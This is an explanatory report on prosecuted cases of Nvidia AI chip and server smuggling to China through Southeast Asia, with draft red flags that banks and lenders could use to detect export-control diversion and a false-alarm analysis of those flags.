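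According to the criminal complaints, the people waiting for the chips thought thieves had taken them. Someone connected to Fortune Global offered an undercover agent $1 million for the chips' return, and an associate wired the money to a bank account the government controlled. Investigators therefore had at least one payment record without needing a bank report.

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, and Hsu agreed to cooperate. Two other men, charged over the warehouse and the attempt to recover the chips, have pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China.

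### The Tampa realtor

A smaller case in Florida would look similar to a bank. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China (Justice Department, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). The buyer was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that two of the defendants owned and controlled. Fortune (2025) reports from the indictment that the defendants found customers in China and placed orders through Janford and another American company. Janford received about $4 million in wire transfers from Chinese firms, according to FDD. The chips allegedly travelled through Malaysia and Thailand between 2023 and 2025.

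A real estate company can lawfully receive money from Chinese home buyers, so the incoming wires alone would have given Janford's bank little evidence of diversion. The outgoing payments would have been more useful, because a realtor's money should go to property sellers, other agents and title companies, and a payment to a computer hardware dealer would have looked out of place. The November 2023 notice has a red flag for goods that don't fit the purchaser's line of business, and Janford fits it almost perfectly. The bank would still have had to recognise the dealer's name or look it up.

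The charges include money laundering, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, compared with 10 for smuggling, according to CyberScoop. Prosecutors normally have to prove specific transfers to win a money laundering conviction, so a trial should make some of the bank records public. The accusations were still unproven when Fortune (2026) reviewed several export-control cases in May 2026.

### The New York server case

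The largest case involves a much more plausible customer. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office, and an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they had a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for its own use, then had them sent on to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

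According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the payments passed through financial institutions in the Southern District of New York, which includes Manhattan. Prosecutors probably included that fact mainly to show that a New York court could hear the case, but it also means that banks required to file SARs handled the money.

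Those banks saw a technology company paying a well-known manufacturer for its usual products, which is not suspicious, though the amounts might have been. Spread evenly over two years, $2.5 billion is about $24 million a week. The servers allegedly diverted during roughly three weeks of spring 2025 were worth seven times as much per week. If Company-1 paid at about the time of delivery, a bank could have noticed a similar jump in payments. But many honest data-centre companies were also growing very fast in 2025.

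Company-1's bank was in a better position. A company that runs $2.5 billion worth of servers has to pay for buildings, electricity and staff, and it should receive money from customers who use the computing power. Prosecutors allege that false lease agreements exaggerated how much data-centre space Company-1 had. The bank could have compared those leases with the rent Company-1 actually paid. However, the bank was probably outside the United States and had no duty to report to FinCEN.

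As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that two of the defendants worked to remove the holds, and that people in the scheme displayed fake servers to deceive the auditors and, later, Commerce Department inspectors. A bank that asked Super Micro about the customer might therefore have been reassured by someone involved.

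On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao, and connected the case to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. The Justice Department announced the charges in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The new allegation matters for banks because it concerns the source of the money. Prosecutors say that Shao "financed the procurement" of servers for Megaspeed and its customers, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

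Shao also allegedly used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. One of these companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to prosecutors cited in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If a payment came directly from that company, an analyst might have found its military work with a Chinese-language web search. If the money first went through another company, the analyst would have had to ask who was funding the purchase.

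By then Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list, as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December 2026. Banks don't normally see such lists, so a bank could have kept processing a company's payments for servers long after the chip maker had put that company on one.

The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty in April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*). The Taiwan manager had not appeared in court by October. Super Micro is not a defendant and says that its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

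### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore is prosecuting its case as fraud against the companies that sold the servers. The charges centre on Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore technology company. Its chief executive and a colleague allegedly told Dell and Super Micro that the servers would go only to authorised users, according to Singapore Law Watch. wiki.sg's *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case* lists Asus as a third supplier and dates the alleged false statements from November 2023 to February 2025. The case involves more than US$390 million, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*. The servers went to Malaysia, and the authorities have said the servers may have contained Nvidia chips.

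The alleged lie was about the destination, so the suppliers could have been paid in full and still have been victims. The suppliers' banks would have seen a cloud company paying for servers. Aperia's own bank had a better chance of noticing a problem, because it could see who was sending Aperia money.

The Star's *Singapore adds charges against men suspected of server fraud* (2025) reports that a Chinese national charged alongside the Aperia executives faces a further charge of unauthorised bank-account use. If someone other than the approved user was operating an account, the bank's customer checks would have covered the wrong person. The timeline also lists a house that Aperia's chief executive allegedly bought for S$55 million between July and October 2024. A purchase that large gives a bank an obvious reason to ask how the buyer made the money.

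In January 2025, Bloomberg reported that American officials were investigating whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips through Singapore. In February, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. In April 2026, prosecutors charged a fourth person, the chief financial officer of Aperia International (Singapore Police Force, *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud*, 2026). In July, the chief executive's lawyers said he and the companies would contest all the charges, according to Singapore Law Watch.

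### Two California dealers and a failed order

The remaining cases provide less information about payments but more about the kinds of buyer involved. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with shipping Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on preventing chip trafficking, dates the alleged exports from October 2022 to July 2025. The scheme apparently began the month the United States first introduced the controls and lasted almost three years.

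In June 2026, a federal judge in the same district sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The sentence is probably from this case. It is short compared with the 20-year maximum for the export-control conspiracy charge in New York.

On 1 October 2026, agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. Prosecutors allege that he sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using paperwork that misstated who would use them. The servers contained A100 and H100 data-centre chips as well as RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 gaming cards. Janford's bank could have asked why a realtor was buying computer hardware, but graphics processors are a normal purchase for a server business, so Earthmade's bank would have had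 to look at the customers who paid the company.

*5G CATS* observes that investigators reconstructed both cases from shipping and payment records months or years later. The payment records were useful, but apparently nobody put them together early enough to stop the shipments.

In March 2026, prosecutors in Atlanta charged three men over a failed server order. They allege that the men tried to buy the servers from a California company and send them to China through Thailand (Justice Department, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). The plan began around May 2023, according to The Washington Times (2026), and Tom's Hardware puts the value of the servers the men intended to order at more than $170 million.

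CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that, according to Nvidia, the men failed its checks and received no chips from it. The seller's side was in a better position than any bank in this case, because a failed order leaves a bank nothing to report unless the buyers try to borrow money or send a deposit. The three defendants were arrested or surrendered in March 2026, more than two years after the alleged order.

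### What recurs

The table compares the seven cases. The values measure different things, so they are only a rough guide to size.

| Case | Buyer or dealer | Value | Route | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Inactive Texas company | $160.8 million bought or sought | Singapore, Malaysia, Canada | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two men deny charges |
| Tampa | Supposed real estate company | About $4 million in wires | Malaysia, Thailand | Four people charged |
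| New York | Southeast Asian company | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | One guilty plea; three others charged |
| Singapore | Cloud company | Over $390 million | Malaysia | Four people charged |
| Los Angeles | Two California residents | Almost three years of exports | Singapore, Malaysia | One prison sentence, probably in this case |
| Earthmade | California server business | Over $300 million | Malaysia, Singapore | Owner charged |
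| Atlanta | Three men acting together | Over $170 million sought | Thailand | Three people charged |

Every case involves Southeast Asia, and Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand each appear more than once. Since November 2026, most exports of controlled AI chips to these three countries, among others, have required a licence. But the region also handles so much legitimate electronics trade that a payment from Malaysia is only weak evidence of diversion by itself.

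False claims about who would use the chips are almost as common. They appear in Operation Gatekeeper and in the New York, Singapore and Earthmade charges. Hsu's supplier had an end-user certificate that was false. Only Operation Gatekeeper has led to a conviction of the buyer, but the allegations are similar enough to suggest that a bank should not rely on such a certificate alone.

In the three cases where the source of the money is clearest, it came from the Chinese side before the chips reached China. Chinese companies funded Hao Global and Janford by wire transfer, and Shao allegedly financed the purchases for Megaspeed. A small company can't pay millions of dollars for servers from its own funds, and a Chinese buyer has little reason to trust it with credit. The money therefore has to enter the small company's account shortly before it leaves, and a bank can see both payments even when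 the sale is on open account.

For an alert, a more important difference is whether the buyers had a real business that would explain their purchases. Hao Global and Janford did not, while Company-1, Aperia and Earthmade at least appeared to. An alert that described only shell companies would match the easiest cases but miss most of the money, because the two shell companies account for about $164 million of the roughly $3.4 billion in these five cases, or 5%. Their share rises to 12% if Company-1's total includes only the $510 million that prosecutors say went to China in spring 2025, instead of everything it bought.

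Other features appear in only one case each, such as the $1 million payment for detained chips, the charge over misuse of a bank account, and the alleged help from employees of the manufacturer. They are interesting to investigators, but one case is thin evidence for a general pattern. The ten-year gap before Hao Global's first order also appears only once, although Janford's business changed suddenly too, as Hao Global's did.

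Prosecuted cases are a biased sample of diversion. American prosecutors are most likely to charge people they can arrest and to use records they can obtain, so six of the seven cases involve American residents, companies or manufacturers. A sale between two Asian companies, paid for in renminbi, would probably never appear among them. The sample also overrepresents people careless enough to get caught, just as the Russian reports probably overrepresented careless buyers.

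### Whether bank reports started any of the cases

None of the seven cases is known to have started with a bank report. Operation Gatekeeper began, as far as is known, with a detained shipment and a tip. In Singapore, the raids followed press reports. Super Micro's audits and the Commerce inspection came before the New York indictment, but prosecutors have not explained what first drew their attention.

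Because SARs are secret, we can infer almost nothing from this about whether banks filed them. The sample is also tiny. Even if bank reports started chip cases as often as they start IRS criminal investigations (11.7%), there would be a 42% chance that none of the seven began that way.

The charges show that financial records helped build cases. Prosecutors used wire transfers to describe how Hsu funded his purchases, charged money laundering in Florida, and traced payments through New York. They could have subpoenaed the records after the investigations began, so the charges don't show that a SAR led agents to the records.

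The dates are more troubling because banks had been on notice since November 2023 that investigators wanted reports about AI chips. Hao Global received its foreign wires almost a year later, and Company-1 made its purchases in 2024 and 2025. Either some banks reported these payments and the reports did not lead to quick action, or the banks did not recognise the payments as suspicious. An alert with better red flags would help only with the second problem.

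### How many chips are diverted

The best recent estimate comes from Nanos and colleagues' analysis of trade statistics, which found $11 billion of suspicious trade for 2026. At their average prices per server, that is about 24,000 to 31,000 servers, or roughly 195,000 to 250,000 chips if each server holds eight.

That range covers only the uncertainty about price. Ordinary servers in the statistics would make the estimate too high, while 72-chip racks and falsely described goods would make it too low. It seems safest to say the number is probably in the low hundreds of thousands.

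An earlier estimate gives a rough check. *5G CATS* cites an estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. A full year at that pace would be $4 billion. That would buy about 175,000 chips at the $22,900 each that Hsu agreed to pay, or 80,000 at $50,000 each, a typical price when the rest of the server is included. The higher estimate for 2026 may reflect more smuggling, more expensive chips or a different method.

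The New York allegations suggest the $1 billion figure could be too low. Prosecutors say one scheme sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China in about three weeks that spring. If they are right, either that scheme made up a large part of the trade or the estimate missed much of it.

An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products "is a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The independent analyst Lennart Heim agrees that schemes the size of Operation Gatekeeper probably can't supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that frontier AI development needs, but he notes that research institutes and military users often need far fewer. The 7,032 chips that Hsu ordered would be about 3% of the estimated flow for 2026, so his case also provides little evidence about the largest buyers.

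Legal sales may reduce the smuggling of some chips. Since January 2026, Chinese companies have had a way to buy H200s with a licence, and H200s were almost half of what Hsu ordered. The New York indictment also covers B200s, which BIS normally refuses to license for China. Smugglers have good reason to shift towards B200s, so future cases may involve fewer chips that a Chinese company could have bought lawfully.

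For banks, the number of payments matters more than the number of chips. Hao Global's first order cost $10.8 million. At that size, a trade of $11 billion a year would amount to about 1,000 orders, or roughly 20 a week, and each could involve several payments. Many orders would never involve an American bank. Even if only a quarter did, there would be about five a week to find, which is close to the weekly number of reports filed under FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT for smuggled goods of every kind.

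## Drafting red flags for AI chips and servers

BIS has already published red flags for diverted AI chips, but it wrote them for the companies that sell the chips. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025) has 11 red flags, seven recommended checks and a list of information that sellers should collect. Much of it would be useful in an alert for banks, once the drafter has worked out which facts a bank can see.

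### What BIS told sellers in May 2025

| Red flag, in short | Who normally has the fact |
|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022 | The seller, for its own sales; BIS |
| The customer received some before October 2022 and far more afterwards | The seller, for its own sales; BIS |
| The customer gives only a home address, for more chips than one person could use | The seller; a bank that knows the quantity |
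| The company has almost no online presence, or its website differs suspiciously between languages | Anyone |
| Nobody can establish the installation address, or where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters | The seller; sometimes the customer's bank |
| The consignee, such as a freight forwarder, has no use for so many chips | The seller; a bank handling the trade papers |
| The customer's address matches or resembles a restricted party's | Anyone with the address |
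| The supposed user's address is a law firm, virtual office or shipping company | Anyone with the address |
| The purchaser is in a country where these chips need a licence | The seller; a bank that knows the goods |
| The data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers | The data-centre operator; its lender |
| A cloud provider can't confirm that its users have no headquarters in China | The cloud provider |

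A bank with only a name and an address can check three of the eleven red flags. Checking the others requires information about the goods, the buyer's history or the data centre. Several apply to domestic customers as well as foreign ones, which matters because the buyers in Operation Gatekeeper and the Tampa case were American companies.

The flag about the purchaser's country is now out of date. It covers countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with some exceptions, so it leaves out the five countries that BIS added in November 2026. Three of those five appear repeatedly in the prosecuted cases.

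BIS also recommends that sellers do the following with new customers, especially customers outside a group of close US allies:

- check when the company was incorporated, and in particular whether that was after October 2022;
- find out who owns it;
- ask whether the goods suit the end user's business;
- tell the customer that US export rules apply to the goods;
- get a certificate that names the end user and the intended use;
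- get a written statement from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers;
- look harder at data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers.

A bank can make the first three checks on its own customers. It can't make the other checks itself, but if the seller followed the guidance, the certificate and the data centre's statement should already exist, and the bank can ask for copies.

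A new alert should not include the 10-megawatt figure. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 10 megawatts can power roughly 1,000 of them, or fewer with cooling. The November 2026 rule on remote access has a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, which 95 of these servers exceed while drawing about 1 megawatt. Banks that looked only at sites above 10 megawatts would miss many that the newer rule covers.

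The May 2025 list seems to be the latest that BIS has published specifically for AI chips. Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), a consultancy note from April, still refers suppliers to it. The joint guidance from the Export Enforcement Five concerns goods for Russia. Since May 2025, BIS has mostly changed or clarified the law around the list. For example, BIS (2026) restated the headquarters requirement.

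### Which Russian flags carry over

The table lists the main flags from the three FinCEN–BIS documents, ordered by the facts they depend on: the parties, the money, the trade documents, the goods, and Russia. It combines flags that repeat each other.

| Flag in the earlier documents | Decision | Reason or change |
|---|---|---|
| A customer refuses to name end users or owners | Rewrite | Add the installation address and the parent's headquarters, which can decide whether a sale needs a licence |
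| A name or address matches a restricted-party list | Keep | Works for any goods |
| A company shares ownership with a listed party | Keep | Check the law on affiliates before issuing |
| A company has little or no web presence | Keep | Cheap to check, but many new firms fit |
| A telephone code doesn't match the destination | Keep | Works for any goods |
| A civilian buyer has a military address | Keep | Rarely visible, because the buyer is usually a middleman |
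| A company formed after 24 February 2022 | Rewrite | Use the buyer's age when it first bought servers |
| A payment comes from a transshipment point | Rewrite | Name the places that money comes from, and require a second fact |
| The payment route changes at the last minute | Rewrite | A change of payer over several months is easier to see |
| One buyer makes small payments to several similar suppliers | Drop | AI servers cost too much for small payments |
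| An open-account payment involves a transshipment point "and/or" a sensitive product | Rewrite | Require evidence of the goods and something odd about the buyer or the money |
| Letter-of-credit papers consign goods to the issuing bank and omit the end user | Rewrite | Keep only the missing end user |
| A freight forwarder or mail centre is the final customer | Keep | Works for any goods |
| Ships behave oddly | Drop | AI servers are valuable enough to travel by air |
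| The goods don't fit the buyer's business | Keep | Fits the Tampa case closely |
| The buyer overpays | Drop | Prices move too fast, and Hsu paid slightly less than usual |
| A buyer pays for low-tech parts by business credit card | Drop | Describes a different trade |
| The shipment contains luxury goods | Drop | Irrelevant to chips |
| Imports rise sharply after 24 February 2022 | Rewrite | Compare the purchases with the buyer's capacity to use them |
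| A company shows signs of Russian military or state work | Rewrite | Find Chinese equivalents |

The flags that carry over unchanged mostly concern names and addresses rather than the goods. Banks already have these flags in the November 2023 notice, so an AI chip alert could refer to that notice and list only the new flags.

The ownership flag depends on a rule that may change soon. In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but it suspended the change about six weeks later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed parent is a good reason to ask questions but does not by itself subject its subsidiary to the same restrictions. If the suspension lapses, a sale to the subsidiary could need a licence because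 of its parent, and the alert should explain this.

BIS's May 2025 flag about differences between language versions of a website is a general substitute for the flags about Russian military work. A more specific version for China could mention the phrase "military-civil fusion" or the certificates, advertised on some Chinese defence suppliers' websites, that allow companies to do secret weapons research. BIS would need to choose the terms and print them in Chinese characters so that analysts could search for them. This flag would mainly help analysts check where the money came from, because the company that buys the servers is usually a middleman in another country.

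### A new date, and the problem of fast growth

In its May 2025 guidance, BIS replaced the February 2022 cutoff with October 2022, the month it first controlled these chips. The new date is much less useful for detecting diversion. After Russia's invasion, a Turkish trading company had few innocent reasons to start buying processors that Russia could no longer get. But the October 2022 controls came less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which started a worldwide rush to buy the same hardware. Most companies that now own AI servers probably bought their first ones after October 2022.

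Elon Musk's xAI, for example, incorporated in March 2023 and had built one of the world's largest clusters of AI chips by the end of 2024. It would have failed BIS's incorporation-date check, while Hao Global, the inactive Texas company in Operation Gatekeeper, would have passed because Hsu founded it in 2014.

A better test would be the age of the business when it first bought servers, counting a change of owner or a return from inactivity as a new start. A 24-month limit would cover Hao Global, which ordered chips as soon as it resumed business. Unlike a fixed date, it would not go out of date. But xAI would also meet this test, so the flag still needs to be combined with others.

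A fixed date makes more sense for the licence requirement that began on 19 November 2026, because a diverter who used to ship servers to Malaysia without a licence now has to find another way, just as Russian buyers did in 2022. The diverter could buy through a country to which servers can still be shipped without a licence, or use the exception for American companies. Morrison Foerster explains that this exception covers a buyer in any of the five countries if its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction. A diverter could therefore set up or buy a small American company and make it the parent of the Malaysian buyer.

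No prosecuted case is known to have used this method, and the rule is only weeks old. But the Texas and Florida cases show that people recruited for these schemes can provide an American company. A flag for American parent companies with no real business would at least be ready if the method appears. Banks should allow for the rule's 30-day exemption for some shipments already in transit, since payments for these could arrive after 19 November and still be lawful.

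Lawful AI companies can multiply their spending on servers in a year, so a sharp rise in purchases is much weaker evidence of evasion than it was for trading companies near Russia. But lawful operators have to pay to run their servers, so growth in purchases should be compared with those payments.

Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 100 eight-chip servers for $40 million and says it will run them itself. At about 10 kilowatts each, the servers need 1 megawatt and use 730,000 kilowatt-hours in a month of continuous operation. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $73,000 a month before cooling. The company also needs a building, or a contract with someone who has one, and it should eventually have income from customers or a parent company willing to fund its research. If its main account shows a $40 million payment for servers but, six months later, still no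 payments for rent or electricity, the bank has good reason to ask where the servers are. The same comparison might have helped in the New York case, which involved allegedly false leases.

### A specimen list

The list below is this reference's own illustration, and neither FinCEN nor BIS has issued or approved it. The dollar amounts and time limits are starting points that a drafter would have to test. G marks a flag about goods, C one about the customer and P one about payments. "Buyer" means whoever pays for the hardware, including a dealer who will resell it. G1 assumes that BIS publishes a dated list of products.

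| | Wording | Where a bank would see it | Supporting case or guidance | Lawful business that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | An invoice, contract or payment memo names an AI accelerator or server on BIS's product list | Trade papers, loan file, occasionally a wire's memo line | FinCEN and BIS, who told banks in 2023 to check goods descriptions | Any permitted buyer of AI hardware |
| G2 | Computer equipment costs $100,000 or more per unit and the papers don't name the processor | Invoice or purchase order showing the quantity | Unit values in Southeast Asian trade data | Buyer of a mainframe or large storage system |
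| G3 | A payment of $1 million or more goes to a company that makes or sells AI servers | Payment message | Operation Gatekeeper | Company buying office laptops from the same maker |
| C1 | The buyer's usual business gives it no use for AI servers | Customer file, website | Tampa case; FinCEN and BIS | Property company investing in a data centre |
| C2 | The buyer began business, changed owners or resumed business less than 24 months before its first purchase of servers | Company register, account history | Operation Gatekeeper; BIS on incorporation dates | AI start-up |
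| C3 | The buyer refuses to say where the servers will run, who will use them or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters | Replies to the bank's questions | BIS, May 2025 | Dealer protecting its customer list |
| C4 | The buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another Group D:5 country, and the buyer shows no licence | Ownership records | BIS, May 2026 | Chinese subsidiary buying ordinary servers |
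| C5 | A buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil relies on a US parent that has no visible business | Ownership records, company register | November 2026 exception; no known case | American start-up opening its first site abroad |
| P1 | Money arrives from abroad, and within ten days the buyer sends a similar sum to a server supplier | Buyer's account | Operation Gatekeeper | Dealer who takes deposits before ordering |
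| P2 | A company with no evident role in the purchase, such as a logistics firm, funds it | Payment message, together with the invoice or customer file | Operation Gatekeeper; New York charges | Corporate group that pays from one central account |
| P3 | A Chinese customer stops paying a server dealer, and a new company elsewhere starts paying similar amounts | Dealer's account history | FinCEN's analysis of the Russian reports | Customer that moves its purchasing office to Singapore |
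| P4 | Six months after buying servers for its own use, the buyer isn't paying for the space, power or staff to run them | Buyer's main account | New York charges; BIS on data-centre capacity | Operator whose affiliate pays the bills |
| P5 | A data-centre company receives large, regular payments from customers with parents in Group D:5 or Macau, and shows no licence | Operator's account, customer contracts | BIS on cloud users; November 2026 rule | Operator below the threshold, or renting out uncontrolled computers |

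Support for these flags varies. Several are based on Hsu's guilty plea. P4 rests partly on allegations that a court has not tested, and P3 on a case about industrial parts for Russia. C5 is a guess about what diverters will do next. A drafter with access to BIS's case files could replace the weaker entries or find better support for them.

### Which flags belong together

The earlier documents mostly let each bank decide which flags to combine. An alert for AI chips could instead recommend that a bank open a review when it finds at least one goods flag together with at least one customer or payment flag.

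The last column of the table shows why. The goods flags by themselves describe everyone who buys AI hardware, and G3 also describes many companies that buy laptops. The customer flags describe start-ups, secretive dealers and Chinese subsidiaries, most of which will never buy a controlled chip. Money that arrives from abroad and soon leaves again is normal for any importer or trading company. A $1.5 million payment from a real estate company to a server maker is much rarer and has fewer innocent explanations.

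Similarly, in the May 2025 guidance, BIS limited the flag for a home address to orders too large for personal use, so a student who buys one graphics card doesn't trigger it. A home address is weak evidence of diversion on its own, but the quantity condition makes the flag a fairly strong sign that the sale is suspicious.

Banks should also avoid counting one fact several times. A three-month-old company will usually have a thin website, a rented mailbox and no trading history, all because it is new. Analysts should count two customer flags of this kind as one, and also look for a red flag in the payments.

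The combinations of flags that matter depend on the type of scheme. For an empty company like Hao Global, the likely set is a large payment to a server maker (G3), a recent return to business (C2) and foreign money that passes straight through (P1). A buyer with a real technology business might show none of the customer flags, so its bank would need to look for outside funding (P2) or for servers that nobody seems to be running (P4). Payments for rented computing power come long after the purchase, so a bank using P5 needs evidence that the data centre already holds controlled chips, which may be in the data centre's loan file or on its website.

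A few facts justify action without a second flag, including a confirmed match with a restricted-party list and, if the bank already knows that the purchase involves controlled chips, an outright refusal to name the end user. Both are among the four flags that BIS singled out in October 2024. Whether a controlled server can be sold to a company with a Chinese parent (G1 with C4) is mainly a legal question, which the bank can settle by asking for the licence.

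Banks should use the rule to decide when to start a review, not when to file a suspicious activity report, because the legal test for filing stays the same. An alert should make clear that a bank with one flag and other worrying information may still have to file.

The hypothetical New Jersey computer dealer shows how a review might go. The dealer, which normally sells to schools, receives $1.8 million from a trading company in Singapore. Six days later it pays $1.6 million to a server maker. The bank now has a goods flag (G3) and a payment flag (P1), so an analyst asks for the invoice. The invoice lists four "computer systems" at $450,000 each, which adds flag G2 and makes AI servers the most likely explanation.

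A sale in 2027 would normally need a licence, so the analyst asks for a copy. The dealer replies that none is necessary because the Singaporean buyer has an American parent. The parent is a three-month-old Delaware company with no website and a mailbox for an address. That fits C5, and the analyst has good grounds to file. If the parent had been a cloud company with hundreds of staff and a data centre in Singapore, she could have recorded that and closed the review.

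### A bank that only processes wires

A correspondent bank in New York sees little more than names and amounts, so it can use only a small part of the specimen list. It can apply G3 if it has the names of companies that make and sell AI servers, which BIS could easily include in an alert. It can look for payments from logistics companies (P2) and for a change of payer (P3) when enough of the payments pass through it. It will often miss P1, because the foreign money may arrive through one bank and leave through another.

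The list for such a bank should therefore be short and consist mostly of names. This fits BIS's existing recommendation that banks screen the sender and the recipient of cross-border payments that are probably connected with exports. Banks should do this before payment, checking against the Denied Persons List, certain military-intelligence users and the most heavily restricted parts of the Entity List. BIS doesn't expect a bank to request more names just for this screening, but the bank may not deliberately avoid learning them.

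Another red flag is several seemingly unrelated senders in Asia paying the same small American company, as happened with Hao Global. A correspondent bank is best placed to notice this because it handles dollar payments for many foreign banks. It can then ask those banks what their customers were buying. They may not answer, but asking takes little effort.

### A trade-finance bank

A bank that issues letters of credit or finances an exporter's orders sees invoices, so it can use G1 and G2 as well as most of the customer flags. Its main problem is that the documents may be false, so its list of red flags should consist mostly of facts it can compare with one another.

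The information that BIS recommends sellers collect is a convenient checklist. It includes the following:

- each company's role in the sale, and a copy of a new customer's business licence;
- whether the customer will use the servers, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out computing power;
- the delivery and installation addresses;
- the headquarters of the customer, the end user and their ultimate parents;
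- the ECCN of each item.

The bank can request the same form from the exporter. If the customer says it will use the servers itself, the delivery address should be a data centre or a company that prepares servers for one. A freight forwarder's warehouse would need explaining. If the customer plans to resell, the form should name the next buyer. BIS notes that a customer's unwillingness to sign such statements may be a red flag.

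Documents can be consistent and still false, so the bank should confirm at least one important fact with someone outside the sale. It could call the data centre, using a number it found independently, and ask whether the centre expects the servers. The answer might be better evidence than another certificate. Calling would be excessive for every computer shipment, but not for an order of several million dollars that already shows two flags.

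### A lender to data centres

A lender that finances servers or a data centre has the most information, because before lending it can read the lease, the electricity contract, the supplier's quotation and the contracts with the largest customers. The lender's list should focus on the buyer's ability to run the servers (P4), its parent (C4) and its customers (P5). The foreign-money flag (P1) is less useful because the lender may be providing the money.

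The lender can also estimate whether a borrower might cross the remote-access threshold of 12 million TPP. A data centre with 200 eight-chip H100 servers has about 25.3 million TPP, so customers with Chinese parent companies would cross the threshold by using a little under half of it. If the borrower expects 60% of its income from such customers, the lender should ask about a licence before it signs. Income is only a rough guide to computing use, since some customers pay higher prices than others.

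The servers are also the lender's security for the loan, so the lender has its own reason to check that they exist. It can record their serial numbers at delivery and inspect them later. A borrower's failure to produce the financed servers at the agreed address would then be an additional red flag that only lenders could use. BIS recommends that sellers visit data centres or use independent auditors, but a lender has more power to insist on an inspection because it can refuse the next payment. The inspector should compare serial numbers and see the machines running, since the New York defendants allegedly deceived auditors with fake servers.

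Legislation could make these inspections easier. Alvarez & Marsal report that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 in March 2026 for the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to verify where exported chips are. They also advise investors to check that their agreements include adequate promises about export compliance. A lender could go further and require the borrower to report any move of the servers, any new parent company and any large new customer from Group D:5.

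American lenders also have a legal reason to ask about a borrower's customers. BIS warns that a US person may need a licence to provide any support, including financing, for training an AI model for a company headquartered in China, if the US person knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Few lenders will know this, but a lender that has read its borrower's customer contracts is more likely to know than a bank that has seen only a wire transfer.

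The lender's list needs an exception for some hardware already in place. A data centre may hold servers shipped without the required licence, perhaps because the parties believed BIS had stopped enforcing the rule. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that, until further notice, BIS is not requiring such data centres to stop using or servicing the equipment, provided they are genuine operators that otherwise follow the export rules. A lender that finds such servers need not assume that the borrower is breaking the law by using them, but it should establish who shipped them and whether the borrower is still buying from the same source.

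## Testing the draft for false alarms and missed cases

A red flag can describe smugglers accurately and still produce mostly false alarms, because lawful purchases of computer hardware far outnumber diversions. Before issuing an alert, a drafter can estimate the share of false alarms with simple arithmetic, then test the flags on invented and real buyers.

### The arithmetic of a rare crime

Suppose American banks handle 100,000 hardware payments in a year and 200 of them pay for diverted chips. These numbers and the error rates below are hypothetical, although 200 is close to the earlier guess that about five diverted orders a week might involve an American bank.

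A loose rule, under which a bank reviews any payment that matches one flag, catches 60% of the diversions and wrongly flags 2% of the lawful payments. A strict rule, which requires two flags, catches 40% of the diversions and wrongly flags 0.2% of the lawful payments.

| | Loose rule (one flag) | Strict rule (two flags) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversions caught | 120 | 80 |
| Diversions missed | 80 | 120 |
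| False alarms | about 2,000 | about 200 |
| Share of alerts that are diversions | 5.7% | 28.6% |
| Alerts per 10,000 payments | 212 | 28 |

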